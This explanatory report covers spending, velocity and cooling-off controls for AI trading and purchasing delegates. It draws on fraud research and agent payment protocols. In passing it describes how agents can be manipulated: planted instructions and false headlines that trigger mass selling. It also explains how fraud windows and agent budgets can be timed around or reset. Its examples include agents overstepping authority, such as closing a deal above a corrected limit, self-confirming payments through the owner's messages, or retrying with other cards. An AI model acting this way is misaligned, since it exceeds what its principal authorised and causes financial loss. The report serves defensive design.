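People who build trading agents from language models have mostly not copied the older controls, at least in academic work. Wang and Saxena found 127 candidate papers published between 2023 and 2026, of which 15 described a distinct trading agent in enough detail to assess. Two experts rated each design with a fixed checklist. Four of the nine ratings covered whether the agent could see a crash coming, react fast, contain its losses and recover. The other five covered attacks, such as false news and instructions hidden in text the agent reads.

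No design received full marks on any of the four crisis ratings, and 12 of the 15 scored zero on at least one. None described a way to halt trading without first waiting for the language model to answer. TradingAgents, which Wang and Saxena call the most widely used of the designs, took a median of more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. No design both recorded where a piece of news came from and checked it against a second source.

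The ratings are based on what the papers describe, so a control rated as missing may exist but not have been written down. To check, Wang and Saxena had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, run three code audits on each of the seven designs that had released code. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. The paper on an agent called QuantAgent described a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss that its released code did not contain. Most of the papers used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old, but their age matters less here than in a test of judgement because the missing limits belong outside the model.

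The seven releases are research prototypes, and none can send an order to a broker. A US broker that connected one to the market would have to apply its own limits under Rule 15c3-5, but those limits concern credit and capital. They would not stop an agent from spending a customer's entire $50,000 balance when the customer had meant to invest $500.

Wang and Saxena then estimated how much harm the missing controls might cause. They gave three newer models a holding of 300 shares and a false headline about an accounting investigation. Two models sold every time and the third sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole holding. In a simulated market, the headline alone moved the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents that behaved like these models and made a decision every four minutes, the price fell by about 9.6%.

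In the 300 runs that included the headline and had 200 or 400 agents, the simulated exchange never paused trading. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, and the price band, which was centred on a five-minute average, moved down with the price. A rule that froze the agents' new orders after a sharp fall, without consulting the model, cut the drop to 1.1%. The rule also caused an average of 0 to 2.4 unnecessary halts in a calm hour, depending on the model.

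The effect of a loss limit also depended on what agents did when they reached it. Agents that stopped trading after a 3% loss no longer deepened crashes that began elsewhere. When agents instead sold everything at that point, each wave of sales pushed others over their own limits, and 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half.

These results depend on how the market was set up. It resembled the market for a thinly traded share, and all the agents made decisions at the same interval. When the intervals varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the price in only 13% of headline runs, though 600 did so in 97%. The advice to stop rather than sell seems likely to apply more widely. A purchasing delegate that reaches its limit should probably stop buying rather than cancel orders or resell what it has bought to get back under the limit.

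### Where a shop differs from a stock exchange

Knight's fault was easy to define because customers had asked for a set number of shares and the router bought and sold far more. The SEC suggested a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The print shop's owner has told his delegate to restock paper and ink, an instruction with no number to check the orders against. A cap on total spending would still have stopped the overnight orders for card, but it would not have caught a single £50 box of the wrong kind.

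Shares also have a second-by-second public price, so software can recognise a suspicious trade by how far it is from that price. Most goods have no such price. A £50 box of card may be a sensible or foolish purchase, depending on what is already in the stockroom.

An exchange can halt all trading in a share, or cancel a trade against the wishes of one side. The 250 sellers of card have no common exchange, and there is no official the owner could call within 30 minutes.

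The shop may be worse off than Knight in one respect, because Knight could sell its unwanted shares to other investors. Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions it had built up, which was ruinous only because the positions were so large. The shop's owner would probably lose more than 7% of what he paid when reselling 5,000 surplus boxes.

Rule 15c3-5 relies on brokers as gatekeepers. Every order has to pass through a broker, and the broker answers to a regulator if it sets no limits on orders. Online purchases have no single gatekeeper, but most need a payment. Wang and Saxena point out that payment systems already apply transaction limits and fraud checks to every payer, human or machine, so an agent talked into a bad purchase still faces "a control it cannot argue with".

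## How velocity limits work in payment fraud control

Many of the limits that payment systems apply to every payer are velocity limits, which cap the number or total value of transactions within a period. A bank's daily limit on cash withdrawals is a familiar example. Banks and payment firms use these limits mainly against thieves, who have to spend quickly before somebody cancels the card. Stotsky (2025), in *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud*, defines a fraud attack as a short sequence of payments at high rates and amounts. A velocity check detects such a sequence by counting the payments or adding up their value, so nobody has to decide whether a particular purchase was sensible.

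### From a count to a decision

Suppose a thief has the print shop's card number and starts buying gift cards with it. Each time a payment request arrives, the payment system goes through the same steps:

1. It finds the group the payment belongs to, here all payments on that card.
2. It adds the new payment to the group's recent ones, by number or by value.
3. It compares the result with a threshold.
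4. If the result is over the threshold, it declines the payment, holds it, asks the customer to confirm it, or lets it through and alerts somebody.

*Railgun* (Gomes, Oliveirinha and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that blocks a payment if the card has made more than four in the last five minutes, so a thief who tried to buy five gift cards one by one in that time would fail on the fifth. Gomes and colleagues, who work for the fraud-detection firm Feedzai, want 99.9% of answers within 250 milliseconds, which leaves no time for a person to review the payment.

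The fraud a count can reveal depends on which payments are counted together. A thief who uses each of 50 stolen cards once never reaches a limit per card, but a count per device goes up with every payment. *GPT-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression in Financial Fraud Detection* (2024) lists card number, device and internet address among the basic data, and describes counts and totals over periods from 15 minutes to 90 days. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025) describes people who open many accounts and charge the same small amount from each to a few colluding merchants, a pattern that shows up only if the system also counts by merchant. A count per card would have shown all 5,000 of the print shop's overnight orders, while a count per seller would have shown just 20 routine orders.

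Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, compiled eight typical rules from earlier research on card fraud.

| What the rule measures | Flags if more than | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Payments per card | 3 | 1 hour |
| Different merchants per card | 5 | 24 hours |
| Total spent per card | $1,000 | 24 hours |
| Payments per card on a new account | 1 | First 7 days |
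| Different payment methods | 2 | 7 days |
| Largest payment compared with the median | 3 times | 30 days |
| Failed payments per card | 2 | 1 hour |
| Different internet addresses per card | 3 | 24 hours |

These rules give a sense of scale but are not any particular bank's settings. The shop's clerk, with a dozen orders a day, would break the first rule only if she did several close together.

The possible responses protect the customer in different ways. An alert helps him learn of the payment sooner but does not stop it. A hold gives him longer to object, which is why banks in Singapore hold some transfers for 24 hours. A request for confirmation both alerts him and gives him time to object, if he answers. A decline needs nothing from him at the time, so it is the surest protection when he is asleep and the payment could not be reversed. It is also the harshest response to a legitimate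 payment.

### Where the window starts and ends

How a system measures "a day" or "five minutes" affects how much money can get through. The simplest method is a fixed window, which resets the running total to zero at set times. If a card has a limit of £500 a day that resets at midnight, a thief can spend £500 at 11:59 p.m. and another £500 at 12:01 a.m., so the customer loses £1,000 in two minutes. A fixed window allows up to twice the limit in a short period around a reset.

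Many systems use overlapping windows instead, which Gomes and colleagues call hopping windows. To apply the rule about four payments in five minutes, the system might start a new five-minute window every minute and check each one. Suppose payments arrive at 12:00:30, 12:02:00, 12:03:00, 12:04:00 and 12:05:12. All five fall within 4 minutes and 42 seconds, so the rule should block the last. But the window from 12:00 to 12:05 misses the last payment and the window from 12:01 to 12:06 misses the first, so no window contains all five and the last payment goes through.

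A thief who knew the schedule could make four payments just before 12:01 and four more just after 12:05, for a total of eight in little more than four minutes. Gomes and colleagues warn that sophisticated fraudsters work out such timings.

A sliding window closes these gaps. Each time a payment arrives, the system recounts the payments in the five minutes before it, so no five-minute period can contain more than four. The system must store every payment until it drops out of the window, which takes a lot of storage when a fraud check looks back over six months. Shortening the hops also adds work, because an hour-long window that moves every second requires 3,600 separate counts for each thing the system measures.

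Even an exact sliding window lets someone spend the whole limit at once. The token bucket, a method from computer networking, limits bursts separately from the long-run rate. The bucket holds a spending allowance of at most b pounds and refills at r pounds an hour. Each payment takes its own amount out, and the system declines any payment larger than what is left. In t hours, nobody can spend more than the bucket held at the start, which is at most b, plus what has flowed in since, which is at most rt:

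spending in t hours ≤ b + rt.

If an allowance starts at £100 and refills at £50 an hour, the most anyone can spend in eight hours is £100 + 8 × £50 = £500. The allowance is capped at £100. Without the cap, a week with no purchases would add £8,400, which a thief could spend in one go. But the cap also makes the system refuse any single order for £120, even if the customer has bought nothing for a month.

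The next table compares three limits that all allow an average of £50 an hour, or £1,200 a day. It shows the most someone could spend under each by choosing the worst moment.

| Method | In one minute | In 8 hours | In 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, £1,200 a day | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Sliding window, £1,200 in any 24 hours | £1,200 | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| Token bucket, £100 refilled at £50 an hour | About £101 | £500 | £1,300 |

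The token bucket lets through slightly more than the sliding window over a full day, but far less in the first few minutes, before anyone has noticed.

A limit can cap spending since the customer last proved their identity, rather than over a fixed period. Under EU standards that took effect in 2019, a card issuer may let a customer tap a card without a PIN for payments of up to €50. The issuer must also track either the total value or the number of taps since the customer last proved their identity, and ask for proof again once the taps exceed €150 or five, respectively. Only that proof resets the tally, so a thief can spend at most €150 under the first measure or €250 under the second, however fast they tap.

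### FedNow's account activity thresholds

FedNow is the US central bank's service for instant payments between banks. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Fraud and instant payments* explains that the recipient can withdraw the money immediately, so any check meant to stop a payment has to happen before the payment goes through.

Since June 2025, banks have been able to set velocity limits on FedNow, called account activity thresholds. According to the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), the service can count an account's outgoing transfers, add up their value, or both, over a period the bank chooses. When a bank signs up to send payments, FedNow sets three limits on total value by default. The Federal Reserve Banks keep their detailed section on the thresholds confidential, but Kazmi (2025), in *News Update*, gives the defaults as $1 million in 24 hours for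 a consumer account and $10 million for a business or government account. Kazmi works for Alacriti, which sells payment software to banks.

These defaults would not have protected the print shop, whose overnight orders came to £250,000, far below the daily limit for a business. All three defaults limit value, so the number of payments is unlimited unless the bank adds its own cap. At $50 a payment, a business account would reach $10 million only after 200,000 payments. The defaults make more sense as protection against someone emptying a very large account.

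FedNow also limits each payment to $100,000 unless the bank chooses another limit, up to $10 million. With both defaults in place, a thief could send ten $100,000 payments from a consumer's account within a day before the threshold stopped him.

The bank, or a service provider acting for it, can change the thresholds at any time. Diana Holshue of the Federal Reserve told Corporate One (2025), which serves credit unions, that a bank can set as many as 25 criteria for the new limits and can treat a new account differently from an established business. The account holder doesn't set any of these criteria, so the shop's owner would have to ask his bank for a lower limit.

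When a payment would exceed a threshold, FedNow rejects it without holding it or asking the customer. The sending bank receives one code if the total value was too high and another if there were too many payments. It is up to the bank to tell the customer.

The check has its own time limit because every payment must settle or fail within 20 seconds. If the check takes too long, the payment continues unchecked and FedNow logs a warning. The bank can look up the warning or, if it has turned on the detailed daily report, find it there. If the thresholds stop working, payments can still go through, and the Federal Reserve Banks will try to tell the affected banks afterwards which payments went unchecked.

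This is a reasonable choice for a service whose customers expect payment in seconds, but it means a threshold does not guarantee a maximum loss. A bank that ignores the warnings could also be as badly informed as Knight Capital, which left 97 emails unread.

### How well counting finds fraud

Research on card fraud gives good reasons to count payments but rarely tests a velocity limit alone. In 2008, Whitrow and colleagues proposed summarising each account's recent activity as counts and totals, updated with every payment. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) describes their approach as the template for later work. For example, *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) uses the number and value of payments over 24 hours for both the cardholder and the shop's payment terminal.

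Sajja summarises two studies of payment counts. Bahnsen and colleagues (2016) found that the number of recent payments and the time since the last one were among the strongest predictors of card fraud, better than details that stay the same from one payment to the next. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2014) considered counts that give more weight to recent payments essential to a working fraud detection system.

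In this research, though, the statistical models combine the counts with other information. A count can be a strong predictor in such a model and still work badly as a limit with the same threshold for everybody. The studies therefore support counting payments more than they support any particular cap. They also concern thieves rather than careless buyers.

Sajja's experiment shows how easily a bank can set the wrong threshold. Banks often cannot share real transactions for privacy reasons, so some generate artificial ones. Sajja trained four programs on real data and compared their output with the original. The output of one program, CTGAN, was nearly as good as real data for training a fraud detector, but it lacked the bursts of payments. The rule about more than three payments an hour flagged 36 percentage points fewer fraudulent cards in the artificial data than in the real data. A bank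 that chose its threshold from the artificial data would set it far too high. The same could happen to anyone who sets a limit for a new kind of payer before there is much real spending to learn from.

Banks also find out slowly whether a threshold is working. The 2019 study left a seven-day gap between its training and test data because investigators need about a week to confirm which alerts were fraud.

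### Twelve honest payments for every fraud

Lowering a velocity limit catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers. Because fraud is rare, most of the customers blocked are usually honest. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A strict rule that flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones would flag 800 fraudulent payments and about 10,000 honest ones. A looser rule that flags 60% of the fraudulent payments and 0.2% of the honest ones would flag 600 and about 2,000.

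| | Fraudulent | Honest | Share of flagged payments that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 1,000 | 999,000 | |
| Flagged by the strict rule | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Flagged by the looser rule | 600 | 1,998 | 23.1% |

The strict rule leaves 99% of honest payments alone, but it flags about twelve honest payments for every fraud it catches. If the average fraud is £200, the strict rule saves £160,000 a day and the looser one saves £120,000. To save the extra £40,000, the bank has to block another 7,992 honest payments, so it gains about £5 for each one. It should prefer the strict rule only if a wrongly blocked payment costs less than £5, including the phone call, the lost sale and the customers who switch cards.

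These figures are invented, and banks seldom publish their own, probably because a thief who knew the thresholds could stay just below them.

The bank could have people check the flagged payments before blocking any. At five minutes each, the strict rule's 10,790 flags would take 899 hours, or a full day's work for 112 people. The looser rule would need 27 people. *PixSim* (2026), an open-source simulator of instant-payment fraud, models this shortage of analysts. Under two of the policies it compares, every wrongly blocked payment is an analyst's mistake. A third policy also blocks some payments automatically, and some of those blocks are wrong too. The fraud detector is also simulated, so the results are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how many customers a real bank would block.

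Adyen, which processes card payments for merchants, combines velocity and amount limits with a machine-learning model, according to *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025). Before using a new rule, a merchant can test it on past transactions to see how it would affect fraud losses and sales. The same article reports that another firm, Forter, has cut false alarms by up to 70%. That figure is the vendor's own best case, so it is a poor guide to what a merchant can expect.

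### A customer with habits and a phone

The thresholds in these rules suit people who shop at a human pace. Sajja describes honest accounts as making scattered payments over a long period, whereas thieves testing stolen cards make a quick burst of small payments and disappear. A person usually needs a few minutes to choose something and pay for it, so five payments in five minutes are suspicious. An AI delegate restocking a shop could place 40 legitimate orders in four minutes and look just like a card tester.

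Many systems compare a payment with the customer's own history instead of applying one threshold to everyone. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses measures such as the amount relative to earlier spending, the time since the last payment and whether it is night, when fraud was more common in its data. A delegate that works through the night would seem suspicious by the night measure from the start, and a new delegate has no history to compare against.

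A long history can also make a mistake look normal. If a delegate has bought too much card stock every night for a month, another excessive order fits the account's pattern. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a fraud-detection system built on a language model, has a similar problem with thieves, and its instructions warn the model that a burst of card testing can produce a "deceptively consistent history".

A bank can also only count the payments it sees. A velocity limit on Annica Benning's credit card would not have counted the swimsuit her agent bought with store credit.

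When a system holds a payment or asks for confirmation, someone has to be there to answer. A shopper at a till can reply to a text message in seconds and complete the sale. Federal Reserve Financial Services recommends that businesses have two people approve certain instant payments, partly because this creates a pause, but both have to be available. If a question about the card orders arrives at 3 a.m., the print shop's owner won't see it for hours. The system can decline everything until he wakes up, but that also stops legitimate orders. If he has given the delegate access to his messages, it might confirm the payment itself, and the bank would record that the customer had approved it.

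## Setting rate limits for AI delegates

Banks base their velocity limits on how thieves behave. The owner of an AI delegate can instead base his on how much he can afford to lose and how often he checks the delegate's purchases, both of which he knows better than he knows the behavior of thieves.

### From a tolerable loss to a limit

Suppose the print shop's owner could bear a loss of £500 and checks the delegate's orders every eight hours. If every order since his last check might be worthless, the delegate can spend at most £500 between checks. He could allow more if he would always get some of the money back. Let T be the loss he can tolerate and w the largest share of the spending that he could plausibly lose. The most the delegate may spend between checks is then

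S = T ÷ w.

If he could resell unwanted card at half price, w is 0.5 and S is £1,000. The limit is for a night when every order is wrong, so w should be based on such a night rather than on the usual error rate. An error rate of 5% would set S at £10,000.

With a £500 limit, the delegate that placed 5,000 overnight orders for card would have stopped after the tenth.

The calculation assumes that the owner actually checks the orders. If the allowance renews automatically every eight hours and he is away from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, the delegate can spend eight allowances, or £4,000, before he checks. A safer design renews the allowance only when he confirms that he has checked the orders, much as entering a PIN resets the tally on a contactless card. This limits his loss to £500 however long he is away, but the shop may run out of paper if the delegate reaches the limit before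 he returns.

A principal can allow more spending if he can cancel orders for free. Suppose he checks every eight hours and will accept at most £500 of spending that he can no longer cancel. If he can cancel any order less than six hours old, only the orders from the first two hours are final when he checks. He could therefore allow £500 in any two-hour period, or £2,000 between checks. A limit of £2,000 per eight hours would not work, because the delegate could spend it all in the first two hours.

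The owner can use the same arithmetic to tell when a delegate is spending faster than he can review. If the shop needs to spend £5,000 in an eight-hour day and he will still accept a loss of only £500, he has to check every 48 minutes.

He also needs time to read the orders he is checking. If each takes 30 seconds, he can read 20 in ten minutes, so he might add a limit of 20 orders between checks. Without that limit, a delegate buying 5p items could make 10,000 purchases and still be within the £500.

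### Contracts, offers and cancellations

A limit on payments does not cover commitments to pay later. If the delegate buys card on 30 days' credit, the shop pays nothing for a month, so a payment limit would not stop the delegate from placing a thousand such orders. Dakota, a company whose software lets AI agents make payments, says that unless somebody checks the remaining budget in advance, a scheduled payment that breaks the limit fails on its due date, "with the payee unpaid and no earlier signal to anyone". The shop would still owe the money, and the limit would only delay payment.

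The counter should therefore deduct the full cost when the delegate makes the commitment. A two-year subscription at £100 a month uses up £2,400, even though the first payment is only £100. (If the owner can leave early for a fee, he could count the fee and the payments up to that point instead.)

If the delegate offers £400 each to 20 sellers of used printers, all 20 could accept, and the shop might owe £8,000. The counter should therefore reserve the full £8,000 when the delegate makes the offers, and hold it until the sellers refuse or the offers expire. Under a £500 limit, the delegate would have to approach the sellers one at a time, which is slower but is what a careful clerk would do.

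A cancellation can move a payment counter in the wrong direction. If the delegate cancels a £300 paper order, the counter may record a refund and allow the delegate to spend more, even though the shop loses a £2,000 printing job for lack of paper. Few owners could price every possible cancellation in advance, so limiting the number of cancellations, perhaps to one between checks, is more practical than limiting their value.

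The Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (AESP), open-source software for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, already treats some commitments this way (Wang, 2026). Before an agent signs an agreement with another agent, AESP checks the price against the agent's spending limits, as if the agreement were a payment, and reserves the money. AESP keeps the money reserved once a signed transaction has left the system, because the agent could still send that transaction to the blockchain.

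### Why a bank's fraud limits fit badly

A delegate's legitimate orders can come in bursts, so the owner has to allow for the largest burst he expects and slow down any orders after it. With a token bucket, a burst of 40 orders at £10 each needs an allowance of £400. To keep total spending within £500 over eight hours, the bucket can then refill at no more than £12.50 an hour, since 400 + 8 × 12.50 = 500. If the owner permits a larger burst under the same total, the delegate can spend less over the rest of the period.

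A delegate uses its owner's real credentials, so even when it buys the wrong things, it passes the device and password checks that often catch thieves. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. It buys $70 worth and then makes two more purchases within the limit. The fourth takes the total over $300, although the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. To catch this, somebody has to keep a running total and compare it with what the consumer authorised.

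A limit on each payment does little against many small mistakes. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, from a banking standards group, includes a sample mandate for an agent that buys office supplies. The mandate requires a person to approve payments above £500, so none of the £50 orders for card would have needed approval. A limit on the running total works better, but a slow loss can still stay under it. If a tenth of each £500 allowance goes on things the shop doesn't need, the owner loses £50 every eight hours, or nearly £55,000 a year.

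Many online services also limit how many requests a program can send them, mainly to protect their own computers. These limits don't measure how much a delegate spends or what it commits its principal to. A delegate can send 100 requests to compare prices and spend nothing, then order 5,000 boxes with a single request. Dakota also tells a program that exceeds its request limit how many seconds to wait before trying again, so the limit would only briefly delay a bad purchase. Dakota sets its spending limits separately.

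### Where to keep the count

If the language model keeps its own running total of spending, the limit is only as reliable as the model. *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, an AWS article republished by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, describes two likely errors: a model may misread a website's response as permission to spend, or pay twice after an unexpected retry. An attacker can also hide instructions in text the agent reads, but those instructions cannot raise a limit that the model doesn't control.

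AESP keeps the count in a separate process and stores it where the agent cannot change it. It takes the amount from the transaction itself, so an agent cannot get around the limit by misstating the price. It also checks the limit and reserves the money in one step. If it checked first and deducted later, a delegate with £40 left could send two £40 orders at the same moment and have both approved. Wang warns that none of this helps if the agent has another way to sign payments.

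The delegate should not be able to raise its own limit. According to HKU SPACE, AWS divides access so that no single role can both raise a budget and spend it. AESP requires a fingerprint or face scan from the owner before it increases a budget.

Which spending the software counts toward a limit matters just as much. Dakota's *Amend a mandate* describes a fault in its earlier design, which counted spending separately for each mandate. To change a limit, a customer had to cancel the mandate and create another, which "silently gave the agent a fresh budget". Dakota now carries the old spending over. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left.

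Dakota also insists on an overall cap before a customer can add a payee, because otherwise each payee may have its own budget. In the print shop's case, £500 for each of 250 sellers would have totalled £125,000.

AESP deducts what a sub-agent spends from its parent's budget, so an agent cannot get more money by creating sub-agents. But it keeps separate totals for each top-level agent and each currency. If an owner runs three such agents and lets each spend $500 a day in each of two dollar stablecoins, the owner could lose $3,000 in a day.

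The safest option is a single count for the principal, covering all his delegates and every way they can pay, but no bank or payment company is likely to see all of those payments. The principal can get fairly close by giving his delegates one prepaid account with only £500 in it. In the AWS system, the user adds money to the wallet through the wallet company's website, which the agent cannot reach, and a new mandate doesn't refill an empty wallet. A prepaid account still wouldn't stop a delegate from buying on credit.

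### What current systems limit

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user approve a mandate in advance, and the shopping agent can then make purchases that meet its conditions. AP2's *Payment Mandate* offers a range for each payment, a total budget, and a recurrence rule for the number and spacing of payments. The shortest interval is a day, so the rule cannot set a limit of £500 every eight hours. However, the user can approve a £500 mandate that expires after eight hours, then check the orders before approving another. A stricter example in the specification has a $200 maximum, one merchant and a one-hour expiry.

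AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the company that supplies the user's payment details, and the card network if it takes part, to check these conditions with deterministic code, so a language model cannot make the decision. If a payment breaks a condition, they send an error to the shopping agent. The protocol doesn't require anyone to tell the user.

An AP2 budget works only if whoever checks it keeps a record of earlier payments. FARIGATE, one vendor's system for checking AP2 mandates, records budgets and recurrence rules but does not yet enforce them. Two developers could also read the same limit as amounts that differ a hundredfold, because the specification defines the range for a payment in whole cents but gives an example with a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars.

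Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments, which lets AI agents pay for online data and content, left its trial phase on 18 August 2026, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Every payment takes place within a session. According to AWS's *Create a payment session*, each session has an expiry time and an optional budget, and the service refuses further payments once the session reaches either. The only limit in AWS's *SessionLimits* is a maximum amount, so a session has no cap on the number or pace of payments.

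AWS's sample session lets an agent spend up to $100 in 60 minutes. That covers about 714 payments at 14 cents each, the average in Visa's study of agent payments, and the session's limits would let the agent make them all in the first few minutes. Developers can set alarms on the speed of spending, but an alarm alone does not block payments. The developer also chooses the session's budget, although the money belongs to the user. The user decides how much to put in the wallet and can withdraw the agent's permission to spend it.

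The card networks have similar plans but describe them less precisely. VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card* reports that consumers can set spending limits, specify types of merchant and require real-time approval for certain purchases. Visa also gives payment companies tools to set spending limits and manage mandates for agents' purchases. These controls cover amounts, but it is less clear whether they limit the number or pace of purchases, or whether the consumer hears about a purchase that goes over the limit.

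Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* is an open specification for proving what a consumer authorised an agent to do. According to AgentLair (2026), a vendor's blog, its conditions include bounds on amounts, total budgets and limits on recurrence. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that Mastercard planned to build the specification into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. A signed record of a limit doesn't stop a payment unless a bank or network checks it, so what happens when an agent reaches the limit depends on that bank or network.

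EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has drafted a proposal for shared "Intent Services", where the companies involved in a payment could register and look up such instructions. If most of these companies took part, keeping one count per consumer would be easier.

AESP has the most detailed budgets of these systems. It can cap each payment, the total over any 24 hours, the total over any seven days and the total for each calendar month. Wang's sample policy sets these caps at 100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 units of one currency. Because the monthly total resets on the first, an agent could spend 8,000 in four weeks that straddle the end of a month. AESP has no cap on the number of payments, and Wang acknowledges that a burst can use up a day's budget within seconds. An owner who can tolerate a loss of 500 and checks every eight hours can accept this, because the burst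 still cannot exceed 500.

When a payment breaks a limit, AESP sends it to the owner for approval and by default waits 30 minutes. If the owner is asleep, the request expires and the payment doesn't happen.

Wang has not yet reported any test results. The planned test includes 1,000 unauthorised requests, but about 950 break one of the policy's written rules, so software that applies those rules correctly should catch them. The other 50 or so are harder to catch and more relevant to runaway spending. Each complies with every rule, but together they may, for example, use up the day's allowance in minutes.

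| System | Amount | Count | Pace | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Per payment, and in total per mandate | Yes | Minimum interval of a day or longer | Refusal, with an error sent to the shopping agent |
| AgentCore payments | Total per session, if set | No | No | Refusal for the rest of the session |
| Visa | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, though consumers can require approval for some purchases |
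| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Per payment and in total | Through recurrence limits | Through recurrence limits | Depends on the bank or network |
| AESP | Per payment, 24 hours, seven days and month | No | Only through the 24-hour and seven-day totals | Request to the owner, which expires after 30 minutes |
| Dakota | Per payee and in total, over a set period | Yes | Only through the totals for the period | Refusal, possibly days after the agent scheduled the payment |

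### Limits that nobody notices

The main objection to all these limits is that they cap the owner's loss without alerting him to it. A delegate could buy £500 of the wrong card, stop, and start again when its allowance renewed. The usual reply is that reaching the limit can trigger a review, in which the software pauses the delegate and messages the owner, who looks at the orders before the delegate can continue. He then learns of the problem when he reads the message, which may be hours before his next check.

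This works only if the message reaches the owner. AESP contacts the owner, while AP2 only has to inform the shopping agent. An agent designed to retry failed actions might then try another card, which is another reason to count across all payment methods.

Reaching the limit also has to be unusual. If the shop normally spends £300 between checks, the owner should review the delegate's spending when it reaches a £500 limit. If the shop normally spends £490, the delegate will reach that limit on any busy day, and the owner may start approving requests without reading them.

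The principal could ask for a warning at £350 and keep the automatic stop at £500. If the delegate places a £50 order every ten minutes, he has half an hour between the warning and the stop. At ten orders a minute he has 18 seconds, so he has to rely on the automatic stop.

A warning may also start the period the law gives the principal to object. Once he has read the warning, he probably has to investigate and promptly object to any unauthorised purchase he doesn't want to keep.

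The reply doesn't help with mistakes that stay below the limit, such as the £50 that the shop wastes every eight hours. The owner has to look at the orders even when no alarm has gone off to find those. If the £50 consists of ten £5 orders out of 100, reading 20 orders at random would take him ten minutes and give him about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

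## Cooling-off delays before a transaction takes effect

A spending limit caps what the print shop's owner can lose, but every order below the cap still goes through at once. A cooling-off delay is a fixed period between when the delegate commits to an order and when the order takes effect, during which the owner can cancel it. Unlike Europe's 14-day right of withdrawal, the delay applies before the seller has the money or any reason to ship the goods.

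### What happens while an order waits

Suppose the delegate orders £1,000 of card at 10 p.m. under a 12-hour delay. The ordering system marks the order as pending and sends the owner a notice with the seller's name, the price and his 10 a.m. deadline. If he cancels before then, the order lapses and neither side owes anything. If he approves it early, it takes effect at once. If he does nothing, a default rule determines whether the order takes effect or lapses.

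The delay gives the owner more time for the four steps of learning, understanding, deciding and getting an objection to take effect. With a delay of d hours, he can rescue the transaction if

L + U + D + E < F + d.

An owner who gets no notice and relies on his monthly statement still gains almost nothing from a 12-hour delay.

The effect of cancelling depends on which step is delayed. Suppose a shop owner uses software to order a card from a seller. He can have the software hold each order in an outbox before sending it. He needs nobody's consent for this, but the seller has promised him nothing and may sell the card to someone else. If the seller agrees to a delay, it can accept the order at 10 p.m., set the card aside and let the shop cancel until morning. A bank can delay only the payment. If the contract is already binding, an owner who cancels the payment keeps his money for now but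 still owes it.

### If the owner says nothing

A 24-hour delay on the 5,000 overnight orders for card, which the delegate began placing at 10 p.m., would give the owner one working day to review them. Reading 120 orders an hour from nine to five, he would get through 960. If silence counts as consent, the other 4,040 would start to take effect that night. If silence counts as refusal, the system would cancel all 4,040, including any that the shop needed. A single command to cancel everything would spare him the reading under either default, if he saw the notice.

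The better default for an unread order depends on how the two possible mistakes compare. Let p be the chance that the order is bad, V the loss if a bad order goes through, and G the loss if the system cancels a good one. Cancelling is cheaper on average when

pV > (1 − p)G.

If 2% of orders are bad, cancellation is the better default only when a bad order costs more than 49 times as much as losing a good one. For a £1,000 order that would be a total loss if bad, the cost of losing a good order has to be below about £20. A routine order that the delegate can place again tomorrow might meet that test, but paper for a job due in the morning would not. If software has flagged the order as suspicious and the chance that it is bad is 20%, the limit rises to £250.

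Cancelling an order unless the owner responds amounts to prior approval with a deadline, like the 30-minute requests that AESP sends when a payment exceeds a limit. An owner who ignores such a request soon learns that the order was cancelled, because his paper doesn't arrive. If the order goes through unless he objects, an owner who ignores the notice may not learn about the purchase until the bill comes.

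### The clearance periods proposed in Australia

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off delays for dealings between AI agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, produced the report for the country's industry department. The delays are meant to guard against an "unsanctioned transaction", in which an agent agrees a deal with another organisation without its principal's authorisation. Once the other organisation has acted on the deal, by shipping goods or hiring subcontractors, the principal cannot reverse it alone.

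In one example, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, its principal realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

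A clearance period would let the principal intervene before such a deal takes effect. But he would have to notice the deal, and he might not look because he believes he has already fixed the limit. The system could also compare the deal with the current mandate when the period ends, which would catch this error even if nobody had read the notice. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for confirmation earlier, before it commits.

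The marketplace or other shared platform would impose the clearance period through its transaction systems. Reid and colleagues also suggest that the platform's terms set cancellation periods for high-value commitments. They accept that a principal can use such a period "only at human speed", and that pauses for human review make a system slower and harder to expand. Their entry on clearance periods does not specify how long the wait should be or cite any test of such a delay.

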